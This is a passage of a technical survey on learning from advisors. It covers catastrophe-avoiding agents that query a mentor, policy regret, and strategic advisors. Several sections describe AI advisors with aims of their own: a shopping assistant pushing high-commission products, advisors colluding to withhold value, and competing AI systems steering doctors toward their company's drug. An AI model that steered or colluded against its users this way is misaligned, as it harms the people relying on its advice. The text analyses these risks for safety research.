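$$\left(N^6 \ln N\left(\frac{1}{\epsilon}+A\right)(\bar t+1)\right)^{1/4}.$$

For ten hypotheses, ten actions and $\epsilon = 0.1$, this factor is at least 82. Even if the unspecified number is 1, the bound guarantees nothing until the horizon exceeds about 46 million rounds, mainly because it grows roughly like $N^{3/2}$, whereas Hedge's bound grows like $\sqrt{\ln N}$.

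### A new policy for every discount factor

The threshold and the interval length depend on the discount factor, so Kosoy's theorem provides a different policy for each discount factor. There is a good reason for this when the environment has traps.

Suppose a fixed policy has a 1% chance of entering a trap early on, after which it loses 1 per round. Its expected regret is about 100 over 10,000 rounds and about 1 million over 100 million rounds, so the average per round stays at about 0.01 for any long run. Running a fixed policy for longer cannot reduce this risk. The probability that it has entered a trap by round $T$ never falls as $T$ increases, so it can approach zero only if it is zero throughout.

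If the agent may choose a new policy for each horizon, it can accept a 1% risk of a trap over 10,000 rounds but only a 0.01% risk over 100 million. The expected regret from traps is then about 100 in the first case and 10,000 in the second, so the average per round falls from 0.01 to 0.0001.

Kosoy's algorithm does this through the threshold $\eta$. The probability that the agent ever drops the true hypothesis is at most $\eta(N-1)$. With ten hypotheses and $\eta$ fixed at 0.001, this bound is 0.9%, and a longer horizon doesn't reduce it. But an agent with a longer horizon can use a lower $\eta$, because it spreads the loss from the extra delegations over more rounds.

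An earlier post by Kosoy, *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, calls a set of environments learnable if some family of policies, one for each horizon, comes arbitrarily close to the best attainable value as the horizon grows. Such a family can exist even when no single policy has vanishing average regret.

The drawback is that the user has to choose a horizon at the start. If she sets the system up for 10,000 rounds and it is still running after a million, she has accepted more risk than she would have chosen for a run of that length.

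### Avoiding catastrophe by asking for help

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, make the total risk the quantity to control. The payoff in each round is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened yet. The product of the payoffs is then the probability of avoiding catastrophe altogether. Regret is the mentor's product minus the agent's:

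$$\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t, m_t) \; - \; \prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t, a_t),$$

where $x_t$ is the situation in round $t$, $\mu_t$ gives the payoff, $m_t$ is the action the mentor would take and $a_t$ is the agent's action.

Even a payoff of 0.9999 in every round gives a product of only about 0.37 over 10,000 rounds. Plaut and colleagues therefore require total regret, not just average regret, to go to zero as the number of rounds grows.

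The agent never observes the payoffs. This is realistic because a driver who overtakes on a bend without crashing doesn't learn how likely a crash was. The agent learns only by querying the mentor, who shows it what to do in the current situation.

To act without asking, the agent has to transfer what it has learned from similar situations. Plaut and colleagues assume that an action the mentor would take in situation $x'$ is nearly as safe in a similar situation $x$ as the mentor's own choice there:

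$$\bigl|\mu_t(x, m(x)) - \mu_t(x, m(x'))\bigr| \le L\,\lVert x-x'\rVert,$$

where $m(x)$ is the mentor's action in situation $x$. If $L$ is 1 and the two situations are 0.01 apart, borrowing the action adds at most one percentage point to the risk.

This assumption is not enough on its own. Suppose the situations are random numbers between 0 and 1, and divide that range into 10,000 equal sections. In each section, a coin toss has already decided which of two actions is completely safe. The other action has a risk that rises from zero at the edges of the section to 1 in 20,000 in the middle, which satisfies the condition with $L=1$.

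An agent that makes 1,000 queries in a million rounds leaves at least 9,000 sections unexplored, where it has to guess. It will guess wrong in about 450,000 rounds, with an average risk of catastrophe of 1 in 40,000 each time. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 0.001%, compared with 100% for a mentor who knows the safe action in every section. Plaut and colleagues use this construction to prove that if the share of rounds with a query goes to zero, the worst-case regret goes to 1, the highest possible value.

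The mentor's behaviour in this example is too irregular to learn from a few queries. Plaut and colleagues obtain a positive result by assuming that the mentor follows a policy from a known class that an agent could learn if there were no danger. The Littlestone dimension is one measure of how hard a class is to learn. It is the number of mistakes an adversary can force on the best possible learner when some policy in the class is always right. For ten policies it is at most three, the same bound as for the majority rule in the section on full feedback.

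Their algorithm combines Hedge, which limits how many mistakes the agent makes, with a familiarity test, which limits how dangerous each mistake can be. Hedge keeps weights over the policies, updates them only after randomly timed queries, and proposes an action. The agent then finds the most similar earlier situation in which the mentor took that action. If even that situation is too different from the current one, the agent asks the mentor. Otherwise it takes the action.

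*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to other learning algorithms. If situations are points on a line of length 1, with $L = 1$, a Littlestone dimension of 3 and 100 million rounds, the settings in its proof give about 1 million random queries and a familiarity threshold of 0.0001.

A learner that saw the mentor's action in every round would make at most 3 mistakes. This learner sees it in only one round in a hundred, so the bound on its expected mistakes is 100 times as high, or 300. Each mistake adds at most 0.0001 to the risk, for a total of at most 0.03. Unfamiliar situations require only tens of thousands of further queries.

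The familiarity threshold and the number of random queries again depend on $T$. Plaut and colleagues say that a standard trick removes the need to know $T$ by starting with a short run and restarting with a longer one each time a run ends. But this does not seem to keep the total risk going to zero, because the total would still include the risk from the early runs.

### From safety to reward

An agent can be safe without being useful, so Plaut and colleagues also prove a guarantee for the reward an agent earns in a Markov decision process, which may have traps and infinitely many states. The agent's regret is how much less total reward it earns than the mentor would have earned in a separate run from the same starting state. If the agent enters a trap in round 1 and the mentor would not have, its regret can be as high as $T-1$.

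The proof splits this regret into the reward the agent loses by choosing worse actions than the mentor would in the same states and the reward it loses by ending up in worse states.

The second part is harder to bound. The agent never sees any payoffs, so its behaviour can't depend on them, and the safety guarantee holds for every payoff function that satisfies the transfer condition. One such function measures the risk that the agent's actions take it somewhere the mentor would not have gone. If the total risk is at most $r$, and the agent can lose at most 1 in each of $T$ rounds by ending up there, the loss from worse states is at most $rT$. Adding the loss from worse actions gives a bound of $r(T+1)$. In the example with 100 million rounds, this is about 3 million, or 0.03 per round.

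This requires the transfer condition to hold for the environment's responses too. An action borrowed from a similar state must lead to nearly the same probabilities for the next state as the mentor's own action would.

If it takes $n$ numbers to describe a situation, the bounds on the average regret and on the share of rounds with a query are both of order

$$T^{-1/(2n+2)},$$

apart from constants and logarithms.

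| Numbers per situation | 10,000 rounds | 100 million rounds | Rounds needed to reach 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 10,000 |
| 2 | 0.22 | 0.05 | 1 million |
| 10 | 0.66 | 0.43 | $10^{22}$ |
| 100 | 0.96 | 0.91 | $10^{202}$ |

*Average regret and share of rounds with a query, with constants and logarithms left out.*

The first row shows the same fourth root as Kosoy's bound. The rate gets worse quickly as $n$ grows because the agent has to ask about every region of the space of situations, and the number of regions grows exponentially. Ten numbers are very few for describing a patient or a street scene, but even with ten the guarantee is practically worthless. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that starting with a set of recorded examples could help a great deal. They also point out that their algorithm needs a perfect way to tell how familiar a situation is,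 which nobody has yet.

Kosoy avoids the dependence on $n$ by assuming finitely many states and hypotheses, and proves that the agent can outperform its mentor. Plaut and colleagues guarantee only that the agent will do nearly as well as the mentor, but their result covers environments in which the agent never sees exactly the same situation twice.

### Who can be the mentor

All these results require one source of help that the agent can already trust, but an agent with ten advisors of unknown reliability has no such source.

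The requirement is strict in Kosoy's case, where even a very rare mistake by the mentor can remove all the protection. Suppose the mentor in the two-world example takes the wrong action once in a million times, and the agent's hypotheses allow for this. The mentor might now take either action in either world, so the algorithm treats both as safe. The agent picks one of the two worlds at random, acts as if it were the real one without asking the mentor, and enters the trap with probability one half. A rule that counted an action as safe only if the mentor took it reasonably often would avoid this failure, but Kosoy's theorem doesn't cover such a rule.

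*Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* allows the mentor to make mistakes, provided they become rarer as the agent's horizon grows. A human mentor is unlikely to become more careful just because the agent plans further ahead.

Kosoy's 2017 post *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* calls its assumptions unrealistic for human mentors. They are especially unsuitable for an AI system meant to prevent catastrophes, because they require a mentor who can already avoid any catastrophe. But *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* argues that the agent has to get its knowledge of how to avoid catastrophes from somewhere. If an action leads into a trap in one world and is essential in another, and nothing distinguishes the two worlds beforehand, no algorithm can guarantee a good result.

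Plaut and colleagues think that every high-stakes application should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that it may be better to give up an application if no such mentor exists.

A good record is not enough to promote one of the ten advisors to this role. An advisor that causes an accident in 0.3% of rounds still has a 5% chance of getting through 1,000 rounds without one, though its chance of getting through 10,000 is practically zero. The record is also little evidence of how an advisor would handle dangerous situations that haven't come up yet. Trust in a mentor has to be based on something else, such as professional training or an understanding of how the system works.

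The theorems do offer a way to get by with a small amount of trusted help. In the example with 100 million rounds, the mentor answers in only about 1% of them. A hospital that cannot have a senior pharmacist check every prescription might be able to have one check about 1% of them.

Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, study an agent that has no mentor but may decline to act. It starts with a policy that works well in familiar situations but behaves unpredictably elsewhere. If the agent is cautious about unfamiliar inputs, its average regret can approach zero when the inputs are independent draws from a fixed distribution. This is impossible if every input is far from anything familiar, because the agent has no safe way to find out which inputs it would benefit from acting on. The approach also requires that declining to act is safe, which is often true for an investor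 but not for a car in the middle of a motorway.

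## When advice changes later conditions

A trap is the extreme case of a more common problem, in which following advice changes the conditions the agent faces later. For example, a shop's prices affect what its competitors charge next week, and an AI system that learns from its users may improve only if somebody uses it. Ordinary regret ignores such effects because it scores every advisor on the history that the agent's own choices produced.

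### A price war without regret

Suppose the bakery has one rival on the same street. Every day one advisor recommends the full price and the other a discount. A discount brings in more money that day whatever the rival charges, but both bakeries do better if neither discounts than if both do. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The losses below are rescaled from the payoffs in *Universal Learning of Repeated Matrix Games* (Poland and Hutter, 2005).

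| | Rival charges full price | Rival discounts |
|---|---|---|
| Owner charges full price | 0.25 | 1 |
| Owner discounts | 0 | 0.75 |

The rival plays tit for tat, charging the full price on the first day and then copying what the owner did the day before.

If the owner discounts every day for 10,000 days, she loses nothing on the first day and 0.75 on every later day, or 7,499 in total. The rival discounts every day after the first. If the rival's prices had stayed the same, charging the full price every day would have lost her 9,999, so her ordinary regret is zero. But if she had charged the full price from the start, the rival would have done the same, and she would have lost only 2,500.

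| Owner's rule | Total loss | Ordinary regret | Policy regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always discount | 7,499 | 0 | 4,999 |
| Always full price | 2,500 | 2,500 | 0 |

Hedge learns the worse rule, which is to offer the discount. The discount's loss is 0.25 lower than the full price's every day, so with the learning rate set for 10,000 rounds, the probability of charging the full price falls to 5% after 500 days and 0.3% after 1,000. Hedge's ordinary regret is still guaranteed to be at most 59.

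The rival does no better if it also minimises ordinary regret. Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues point out in *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (2026) that two such players end up in permanent mutual defection, which here means a price war. With the paper's payoffs, each player then earns 0.2 per round, compared with 0.6 if both play tit for tat.

### Policy regret

Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, introduced policy regret to correct this. They let the loss in round $t$ depend on every choice the agent has made so far, and write it as $\ell_t(i_1,\dots,i_t)$. Policy regret is

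$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell_t(i_1,\dots,i_t)\right] - \min_i \sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell_t(i,\dots,i).$$

Ordinary regret uses $\ell_t(i_1,\dots,i_{t-1},i)$ in the last sum. This is the loss from following advisor $i$ in round $t$ under the conditions produced by the agent's actual earlier choices. When the losses are fixed in advance, the two definitions agree.

As with traps, an agent can even keep its ordinary regret low by making every advisor do badly.

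No algorithm can guarantee vanishing policy regret if the agent's choices can affect losses indefinitely. Arora and colleagues prove this with an example in which the first choice fixes all later losses. The agent follows a particular advisor with probability $p$ in round 1. If it follows that advisor, every later loss is 1, and otherwise every later loss is 0. The expected policy regret is $p(T-1)$, while the ordinary regret is zero. With ten advisors, the agent must follow at least one with a probability of 10% or more, so the policy regret over 10,000 rounds can be about 1,000. If instead only the agent's least likely first choice leads to zero loss, the expected policy regret is about 9,000.

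The world can also make a particular algorithm perform badly without a trap. In another of their examples, the world uses the agent's past choices to compute the probability that EXP3 would follow each advisor next, and sets that advisor's loss equal to this probability. EXP3 then keeps spreading its choices almost evenly. With ten advisors it loses about 0.1 per round, or 1,000 over 10,000 rounds. An agent that followed any one advisor throughout would lose only about 16 in total, because the computed probability for that advisor would soon fall towards zero.

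### Acting in blocks

The rival in the price war remembers only one day, so a simple change is enough. The agent divides the run into blocks, follows one advisor throughout each block, and judges that advisor by its average loss over the block. The table gives these averages for the bakery. The first number in each cell applies if the owner charged full price on the day before the block, and the second applies if she discounted.

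| Length of block | Full price | Discount |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.25 or 1 | 0 or 0.75 |
| 2 days | 0.25 or 0.625 | 0.375 or 0.75 |
| 10 days | 0.25 or 0.325 | 0.675 or 0.75 |

With one-day blocks, the discount looks better by 0.25 regardless of what happened before. With two-day blocks, the full price looks better by 0.125, so an algorithm that learns from these averages will come to choose the full price.

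Arora and colleagues prove that this works for any world whose losses depend only on the current choice and the last $m$ choices. Let $R(J)$ be an algorithm's bound on ordinary regret over $J$ rounds when the losses may respond to the agent. If the algorithm chooses once per block of $\tau$ rounds, with $\tau$ greater than $m$, its policy regret is at most

$$\tau R\!\left(\frac{T}{\tau}\right) + \frac{Tm}{\tau} + \tau.$$

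The first term is the regret over $T/\tau$ blocks, each counted $\tau$ times. The second term covers the first $m$ rounds of each block, when earlier advisors can still affect the losses. In each of those rounds, the loss differs by at most 1 from what it would have been if the agent had followed the current advisor from the beginning. After that, the losses are the same. The last term covers an unfinished block at the end.

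Longer blocks reduce the second term but leave the algorithm fewer chances to learn. For EXP3, the bound is smallest when $\tau$ grows like $T^{1/3}$, which gives a policy regret bound of order $T^{2/3}$. With ten advisors, a memory of one round and 10,000 rounds, the blocks are four rounds long and the bound is about 5,040, or 0.50 per round. Reducing the per-round bound to 0.05 takes ten million rounds. If customers remember a bad loaf for 30 days, the bound for a 10,000-day run exceeds 10,000 at every block length, so it guarantees nothing.

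Full feedback helps much less than it did against a fixed sequence, because it shows the agent only how the other advisors would have done after the agent's own past choices. Feng and Loh (2018), in *Online learning with graph-structured feedback against adaptive adversaries*, prove that even with full feedback and a memory of one round, policy regret must grow like $T^{2/3}$, apart from logarithms. In their hard case, the quality of a choice shows up one round late and only for the advisor the agent followed, so seeing all the current losses reveals no more than bandit feedback would. Their proof establishes little beyond this rate, since the lower bound on policy regret for 10,000 rounds is only 0.07.

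A fee for changing advisors is a milder form of memory, because the only past choice it depends on is the last one.

| What the losses depend on | Full feedback | Bandit feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Current choice only | $\sqrt{T}$ | $\sqrt{T}$ |
| Current choice, plus a fee for changing | $\sqrt{T}$ | $T^{2/3}$ |
| Current choice and a fixed number of past choices | $T^{2/3}$ | $T^{2/3}$ |
| All past choices | $T$ | $T$ |

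*Growth of the lowest policy regret an agent can guarantee, apart from constants and logarithms.*

### Longer and longer stretches

The agent follows one advisor per block, and each block has to be longer than the world's memory. The agent usually doesn't know how long that memory is, but it can keep lengthening the blocks until they exceed any fixed length.

Poland and Hutter credit de Farias and Megiddo with recognising that an agent in a responsive world has to look beyond an advisor's short-term results. De Farias and Megiddo also used tit for tat as their motivating example. According to Arora and colleagues, de Farias and Megiddo assume that the agent can estimate the value of any fixed action by repeating it for long enough, no matter when it starts. This assumption rules out traps and worlds in which the first choice decides everything.

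Poland and Hutter's algorithm either explores an advisor picked at random or adds random noise to the advisors' estimated records and follows the one that then looks best. It uses only the losses of the advisor it is following. The average regret shrinks at least as fast as $T^{-1/10}$. With constants left out, this bound reaches 0.1 only after ten billion rounds. Under the theorem's settings, the stretches lengthen so slowly that they reach a length of three rounds only after nearly 13,000 rounds.

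In simulations, Poland and Hutter used faster-growing stretches and 16 advisors, each of which chose its next move based on the two players' last moves. Within 20,000 rounds, the algorithm learned to cooperate with tit for tat. It also learned to cooperate with a stricter opponent that cooperated only after three cooperative moves in a row. A Bayesian planner learned much faster against tit for tat but never learned to cooperate with the stricter opponent. When the algorithm played against a copy of itself, the two usually ended up defecting.

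Poland and Hutter's guarantee is also weaker than a bound on policy regret. They describe an "unfair" world with two actions, in which the agent loses nothing as long as it repeats its first action. Once it tries the other, it loses 1 in every later round whatever it does. Any sensible agent will try both actions and lose heavily compared with an advisor who never changed. They therefore compare the agent's performance with what an advisor could achieve from the agent's own situation. Once the agent has tried both actions, no advisor can do better, so the agent has almost no regret by this measure.

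### When short memories have long effects

If the advisors react to the rival, testing one over a block of days can give a misleading result even when the rival has a short memory. Suppose one of the bakery's advisors recommends tit for tat. If the owner had followed it from the start, both bakeries would have charged the full price every day, for a loss of 0.25 per day. But if she first tries it after a day on which both discounted, each bakery copies the other's discount forever, for a loss of 0.75 per day. No block is long enough to reveal the lower loss, even though neither bakery remembers more than one day.

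Liu and colleagues make this objection to bounded-memory results in general. An early change can alter what the opponents see and so affect play long afterwards, even if every player has a short memory. Their measure, Repeated Policy Regret, compares the agent with benchmark strategies that may react to the history and change over time. They prove that this regret can vanish only if there are limits on how much the benchmark strategy changes and on how much both it and the opponents remember.

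In *On the impossibility of achieving no regrets in repeated games*, Schlag and Zapechelnyuk (2012) prove the more pessimistic result that achieving no regret is impossible if even one player is slightly responsive. Hedge's guarantee still holds because it takes the opponents' actual moves as given. In a working paper on the same question, they explain that an agent can no longer be sure of achieving no regret once regret takes the opponents' reactions into account.

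If later losses respond even slightly to an agent's choices, its average policy regret may never vanish. In a milder version of the example with the fixed first choice, one of two first choices raises every later loss by 0.01. An agent that makes that choice with probability one half has an average policy regret of about 0.005, however long it plays.

In *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies*, Loftin and Oliehoek (2022) prove a similar result for partners instead of rivals, showing that reliable learning is impossible without restrictive assumptions about how those partners adapt.

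### When low regret of one kind means high regret of the other

Arora, Dinitz and colleagues (2018) show in *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* that an agent sometimes cannot keep both kinds of regret low, even if conditions depend only on its last two choices.

In their example, the agent chooses in every round whether to stay or leave. If it stayed in both of the previous two rounds, staying again pays 1/2 and leaving pays 1. Otherwise it receives nothing. An agent that always stays earns 1/2 per round, which is the most any agent can earn in the long run, so it has no policy regret. But given its actual history, leaving would have paid 1 in nearly every round, so its average ordinary regret is 1/2.

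To avoid ordinary regret, the agent has to leave nearly every time that leaving earns a reward. It then has to stay for two rounds without reward before leaving can earn one again. Its average reward is at most 1/3 per round, so its average policy regret is at least 1/6. This applies to the version in the paper's appendix. The symmetrical version in the main text doesn't show the conflict, because an agent that alternates between the two actions, taking each twice in a row, averages 1/2 per round and has no regret of either kind.

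The conflict disappears when two players face each other and both use stable algorithms with low ordinary regret. An algorithm is stable if changing its last few observations would hardly change its next choice. Arora and colleagues prove that both players then have vanishing policy regret too, and that Hedge and EXP3 are stable enough. Tit for tat is not stable, because a single observation determines its next move.

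However, the policy regret in this theorem only compares what happened with what would have happened if the agent had changed its last few choices. A stable opponent hardly reacts to so short a change, so the guarantee is weaker than it seems. It doesn't cover an opponent who would have reacted slowly over hundreds of rounds.

### Advisors that learn only when chosen

The problem can arise even when the agent has no effect on the rest of the world, because the advisors themselves may change as the agent follows them. Suppose advisor A always has a loss of 0.3. Advisor B has a loss of 0.6 the first hundred times the agent follows it, and 0.1 after that. An agent that gives up on B after a few tries loses about 3,000 over 10,000 rounds, while following B from the start would have lost 1,050. The agent still has no ordinary regret towards B, because B would have done worse than A in every round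 without being followed a hundred times first.

In *Learning to Use Learners' Advice*, Singla, Hassani and Krause (2017) study advisors that learn only from the rounds in which the agent follows them. They assume that each advisor's own average regret would vanish if the agent always followed that advisor. They prove that the agent still cannot guarantee vanishing regret relative to the best advisor, even if all losses are fixed in advance and the agent sees every loss and knows exactly how each advisor learns.

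The construction is easiest to follow as a year of twelve equal months. The learning advisor uses Hedge to choose between options 1 and 2. The other advisor always recommends the same option.

| Months | Loss of option 1 | Loss of option 2 |
|---|---|---|
| January to March | 1 | 0.5 |
| April to June | 0 | 0.5 |
| July to November | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| December | 0 | 0.5 |

The learning advisor soon settles on option 2, which has the lower total loss for the first half of the year. From April to June the fixed advisor does very slightly better than option 2, with a loss of at least 0.485. The agent can't tell yet whether this will continue. On another possible sequence of losses, identical so far, the agent would have lasting regret if it followed the learning advisor for more than two of these three months. It must therefore follow the fixed advisor for about a month.

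During that month, the learning advisor misses the evidence that option 1 has improved. With complete feedback, it would have found that the options had equal total losses at the end of June, and it would have switched to option 1 in December. Without that feedback, option 1 still appears to be behind by half a month's worth of loss, and it catches up only at the very end of December. The agent returns to the learning advisor in July and so gets the wrong recommendation throughout December.

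Measured in months of maximum loss, option 1 loses 3 + 0 + 2.5 + 0 = 5.5 over the year, and the agent loses at least 1.5 + 1.455 + 2.5 + 0.5 = 5.955. Dividing the difference by twelve gives a regret of at least 91/2400, or about 0.038, per round, which doesn't shrink if the year contains more rounds. An agent can avoid this regret only by accepting lasting regret on one of the other two sequences in the construction.

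Singla and colleagues solve the problem by letting the agent decide whether the advisor it has just followed may learn from the round, which takes one bit of communication. Their algorithm, LearnExp, chooses advisors much as EXP3 does. After following an advisor that it had probability $p$ of choosing, it passes on the feedback with probability $\eta/(Np)$, so every advisor has the same overall probability, $\eta/N$, of learning from a round.

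For example, with two advisors and $\eta = 0.1$, an advisor that the agent follows in 90% of rounds receives feedback on about 5.6% of those rounds, and one that the agent follows in 10% of rounds receives feedback on half of them. Both learn from 5% of all rounds, drawn at random from the whole run, so neither misses a particular period.

LearnExp's regret is of order $T^{2/3}$ if the advisors learn as fast as Hedge, and of order $\sqrt{T}$, like that of EXP3, if they don't learn at all. The proof also requires the advisors to learn smoothly from sparse feedback, and Singla and colleagues show that a broad class of gradient-based methods does so.

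When providers update AI advisors on feedback from use, a user's choices can affect an advisor's later losses. If a provider trains a system on feedback from millions of people, one user hardly affects it and can treat its losses as independent of her choices. An organisation has more influence if the system stores its corrections or the provider fine-tunes the system on its cases. If a hospital stops using such a system for three months, the system may miss a change in the guidelines. The system's recent record would then understate how well it could have performed had the hospital kept using it, even if the system has no aims of its own.

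The hospital could follow LearnExp and give each system corrections on an equally large random sample of cases. But it would then withhold most corrections from the system it uses most, and that system would learn more slowly. If the hospital can work out how every system's recommendation would have turned out, it can give all of them feedback on every case. What the systems learn then doesn't depend on the hospital's choices, and Hedge's ordinary guarantee is enough as long as the patients' cases don't depend on those choices either.

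## When advisors have aims of their own

The learning advisors in the previous section changed as the agent followed them, but not on purpose. Other advisors can decide how good their advice will be, and a company that gives advice may earn more when that advice is worse for the user. For example, a company's shopping assistant could recommend the product that earns the company the highest commission.

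*Multi-armed Bandit Problems with Strategic Arms* (Braverman, Mao and colleagues, 2017) models advisors that can keep part of the value they produce. In each round, the agent follows one advisor, which produces a value between 0 and 1 and chooses how much to pass on. The agent sees only what it receives, and the other advisors get nothing. Each advisor therefore wants to keep as much as possible per round but also to be followed often.

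Suppose advisor A produces 1 each time the agent follows it, advisor B produces 0.8, and the agent uses EXP3, the version of Hedge for bandit feedback. If the advisors compete, A passes on slightly more than 0.8 to the agent, which B can't match. The agent soon follows A nearly all the time, so A keeps about 0.2 per round and B keeps nothing. If both advisors pass on nothing, EXP3 follows each of them about half the time, so A keeps an average of 0.5 per round and B keeps 0.4. Both advisors prefer this, but over 10,000 rounds the agent receives nothing, compared with about 8,000 if they compete.

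The agent's regret is still zero, because the other advisor wouldn't have passed anything on either. Policy regret, which compares the agent with one that followed a single advisor from the start, doesn't reveal the problem, because an advisor that knows the agent will always follow it has no reason to pass anything on.

### How the advisors share the market

Each advisor could try to cheat the others by passing on a little to attract more rounds. If the advisors can see what the others pass on, they can prevent this with a threat. Each passes on nothing until another passes on something, and from then on passes on everything.

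Suppose both advisors produce 1 per round and A cheats. B now passes on 1 in every round, so whatever A keeps when the agent follows it adds to the agent's regret towards B. EXP3's regret bound for two advisors and 10,000 rounds is 167. Including the round in which it first cheats, A can therefore expect to keep at most 168 from then on, compared with about 5,000 over a full run of sharing. The threat works because the agent's low regret ensures that the agent will leave A for B.

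Braverman and colleagues prove that advisors can collude even if they see only whom the agent follows. An advisor passes on a small part of its reward only when the agent has followed it less often than its rival and is less likely to follow it next. An algorithm with low regret has to respond to these rewards, so it follows the two advisors nearly equally often. If one advisor still falls too far behind, it starts passing on all of its reward.

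The result is an approximate equilibrium, in which no advisor can gain more than a vanishing amount per round by changing only its own behaviour. The agent's average income also goes to zero, though slowly. Even with the lowest regret that the theorem covers, the token payment is 0.17 in a run of 10,000 rounds and 0.02 in a run of 100 million.

Equal shares don't suit an advisor who is much better than its rival. If A produces 1 and B only 0.1, A would rather compete and keep 0.9 per round than share equally and keep 0.5. Two advisors can solve this by dividing the rounds in proportion to the values they produce. A then gets 91% of the rounds and keeps 0.91 per round on average, which is slightly better than competing. With more than two advisors, the proof covers only equal shares, which work only if the two best advisors are close in value. For ten advisors, the second-best must produce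 at least 90% as much as the best.

These theorems show that a bad equilibrium exists, but they don't show that advisors will find it. Advisors have to know the agent's algorithm and compute its probabilities to make the token payments at the right times. Braverman and colleagues leave open whether the same algorithms also have equilibria in which the agent does well.

### Asking for the second-best offer

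An agent can do better by giving up on low regret for every possible sequence. Braverman and colleagues propose a procedure similar to a second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid:

1. Follow each advisor once, and treat what it passes on as a report of the average value it produces.
2. Tell the advisor with the highest report what the second-highest was, and follow it for as long as it passes on that amount in every round.
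3. At the end, follow each advisor for a few more rounds and let it keep everything. The higher its report was, the more of these rounds it gets.

The last step gives advisors a reason to report honestly. An advisor that produces $\mu$ per round and reports $w$ gives up $w$ in the first round. The number of free rounds it gets grows like $\ln w$, and each is worth $\mu$, so it chooses $w$ to maximise $\mu \ln w - w$. The maximum is at $w = \mu$, the true value.

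In the example, the agent receives 0.8 in about 9,992 of the 10,000 rounds. Every advisor has a best strategy that doesn't depend on what the others do, so no advisor can gain from threats or promises. No procedure with this property can guarantee the agent the second-highest value plus any fixed fraction of the gap to the highest.

A serious weakness of the procedure is that the agent does all its learning at the start, on the assumption that each advisor's average value stays the same. If B improves after its first report, the agent does not detect the change.

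### Paying for effort

Advisors in this model gain whatever the agent doesn't receive. A contract can change that by paying them more when the agent does well. *Repeated Contracting with Multiple Non-Myopic Agents* (Collina, Gupta and Roth, 2024) gives the example of a college endowment that hires one of several fund managers each round. The managers choose their level of effort, which the endowment can't observe, and receive a share of the return.

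Suppose a manager gets 10% of the return, the return equals the effort, and an effort of $a$ costs the manager $0.1a^2$. A manager with a guaranteed contract for the whole run would choose an effort of 0.5, because that maximises $0.1a - 0.1a^2$. The endowment would receive 0.45 per round after paying the manager.

The endowment wants to do at least as well as it would have done by guaranteeing the best manager a contract. Collina and colleagues show that it can if its selection rule has low ordinary regret and is monotone, meaning that a manager's higher return in one round never makes the endowment less likely to choose that manager later. A manager who makes an effort of 0.4 could then raise it to 0.5 and earn more in that round, 0.025 instead of 0.024, without hurting its chances of being chosen later. An effort below 0.5 is therefore never the manager's best choice, but an effort above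 0.5 may be, because it can win future business.

The best manager's actual returns are therefore at least as high as they would have been under the guaranteed contract, so an ordinary regret bound against the actual returns also bounds policy regret. This holds even if the managers have mistaken beliefs about the market.

For a specific monotone algorithm with $k$ managers, the bound is

$$2\sqrt{k}\,(\ln k)^{1/4}\,T^{3/4}.$$

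For ten managers and 10,000 rounds, this bound is about 7,790, or 0.78 per round. Reducing the per-round figure to 0.1 takes about 37 million rounds. An endowment that reviews its managers every quarter will never have enough rounds for the guarantee to be useful, although the argument about effort doesn't depend on the number of rounds.

The theorem also assumes an equilibrium in which managers respond to events in the market but not to what other managers have done. Collina and colleagues prove that such an equilibrium always exists, and choose it because it avoids "the complexities of collusion and threats". Braverman's advisors use collusion and threats to share the market. A monotone rule therefore gives managers a reason to work harder if they act independently, but the theorem doesn't show that they will act independently.

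A manager who gets 10% of all returns should also pay the endowment 10% of any loss, which few managers would accept. The endowment can instead keep a running account for each manager, settle it at the end, and cancel the debt if the balance is negative. A manager deep in debt might then stop caring about further losses. To prevent large debts, the endowment uses a rule with low swap regret, meaning it could not have done much better by replacing one manager with another option every time it had chosen that manager. Since an index fund is always available as an alternative, no manager can lose much relative to it. However, even successful managers have to wait until the end for their money.

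### Competition among misaligned advisors

An advisor may care less about payment than about what the user does. In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025) study a user who can consult several AI systems, each of which aims to steer her decisions in a different direction. They ask when she can do as well as she would with a single system that fully shared her goals.

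Suppose three drug companies each offer doctors an AI system. Each system values the patient's benefit, plus an extra 0.3 if the doctor prescribes its own company's drug. None of them is a trustworthy advisor, but the average of their three goals is the patient's benefit plus 0.1, whichever of the three drugs the doctor chooses. Adding the same amount to every option doesn't change which one is best, so the drug that scores highest on the average is also the best for the patient, which is what the doctor wants.

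The general condition is that some weighted average of the advisors' utilities, plus a constant, matches the user's utility to within an error $\varepsilon$ for every action and every state of the world:

$$\Bigl|\sum_i w_i U_i(a,y) + c - u(a,y)\Bigr| \le \varepsilon .$$

The weights $w_i$ cannot be negative and add up to 1. The user doesn't need to know them.

Each provider first commits to a rule for how its system will converse, as a company does when it releases a model with fixed weights. The user knows all the rules and chooses her best response. In one version of the game, she evaluates every system and then uses only the one best for her. Collina and colleagues prove that in every Nash equilibrium among the providers, her expected utility is at most $2\varepsilon$ below what a perfectly aligned system would give her.

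The proof is by contradiction. If the user were doing worse than this, any provider could win her over by switching to the rule that a perfectly aligned system would use, and the outcome would be the same whichever provider switched. In an equilibrium, no provider gains by switching, so the weighted average of their utilities would not rise. That average matches the user's utility to within $\varepsilon$, so she could gain at most $2\varepsilon$ from the switch, which contradicts the assumption.

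If she consults all the systems for each decision, the same bound holds provided that an aligned system could tell her enough to identify the best action. Collina and colleagues also analyze a less sophisticated user, who honestly reports her current estimates and sometimes picks an inferior action. The bound for this user has additional error terms, which for a choice between two actions add up to less than 0.1 only after more than $10^{28}$ rounds of conversation.

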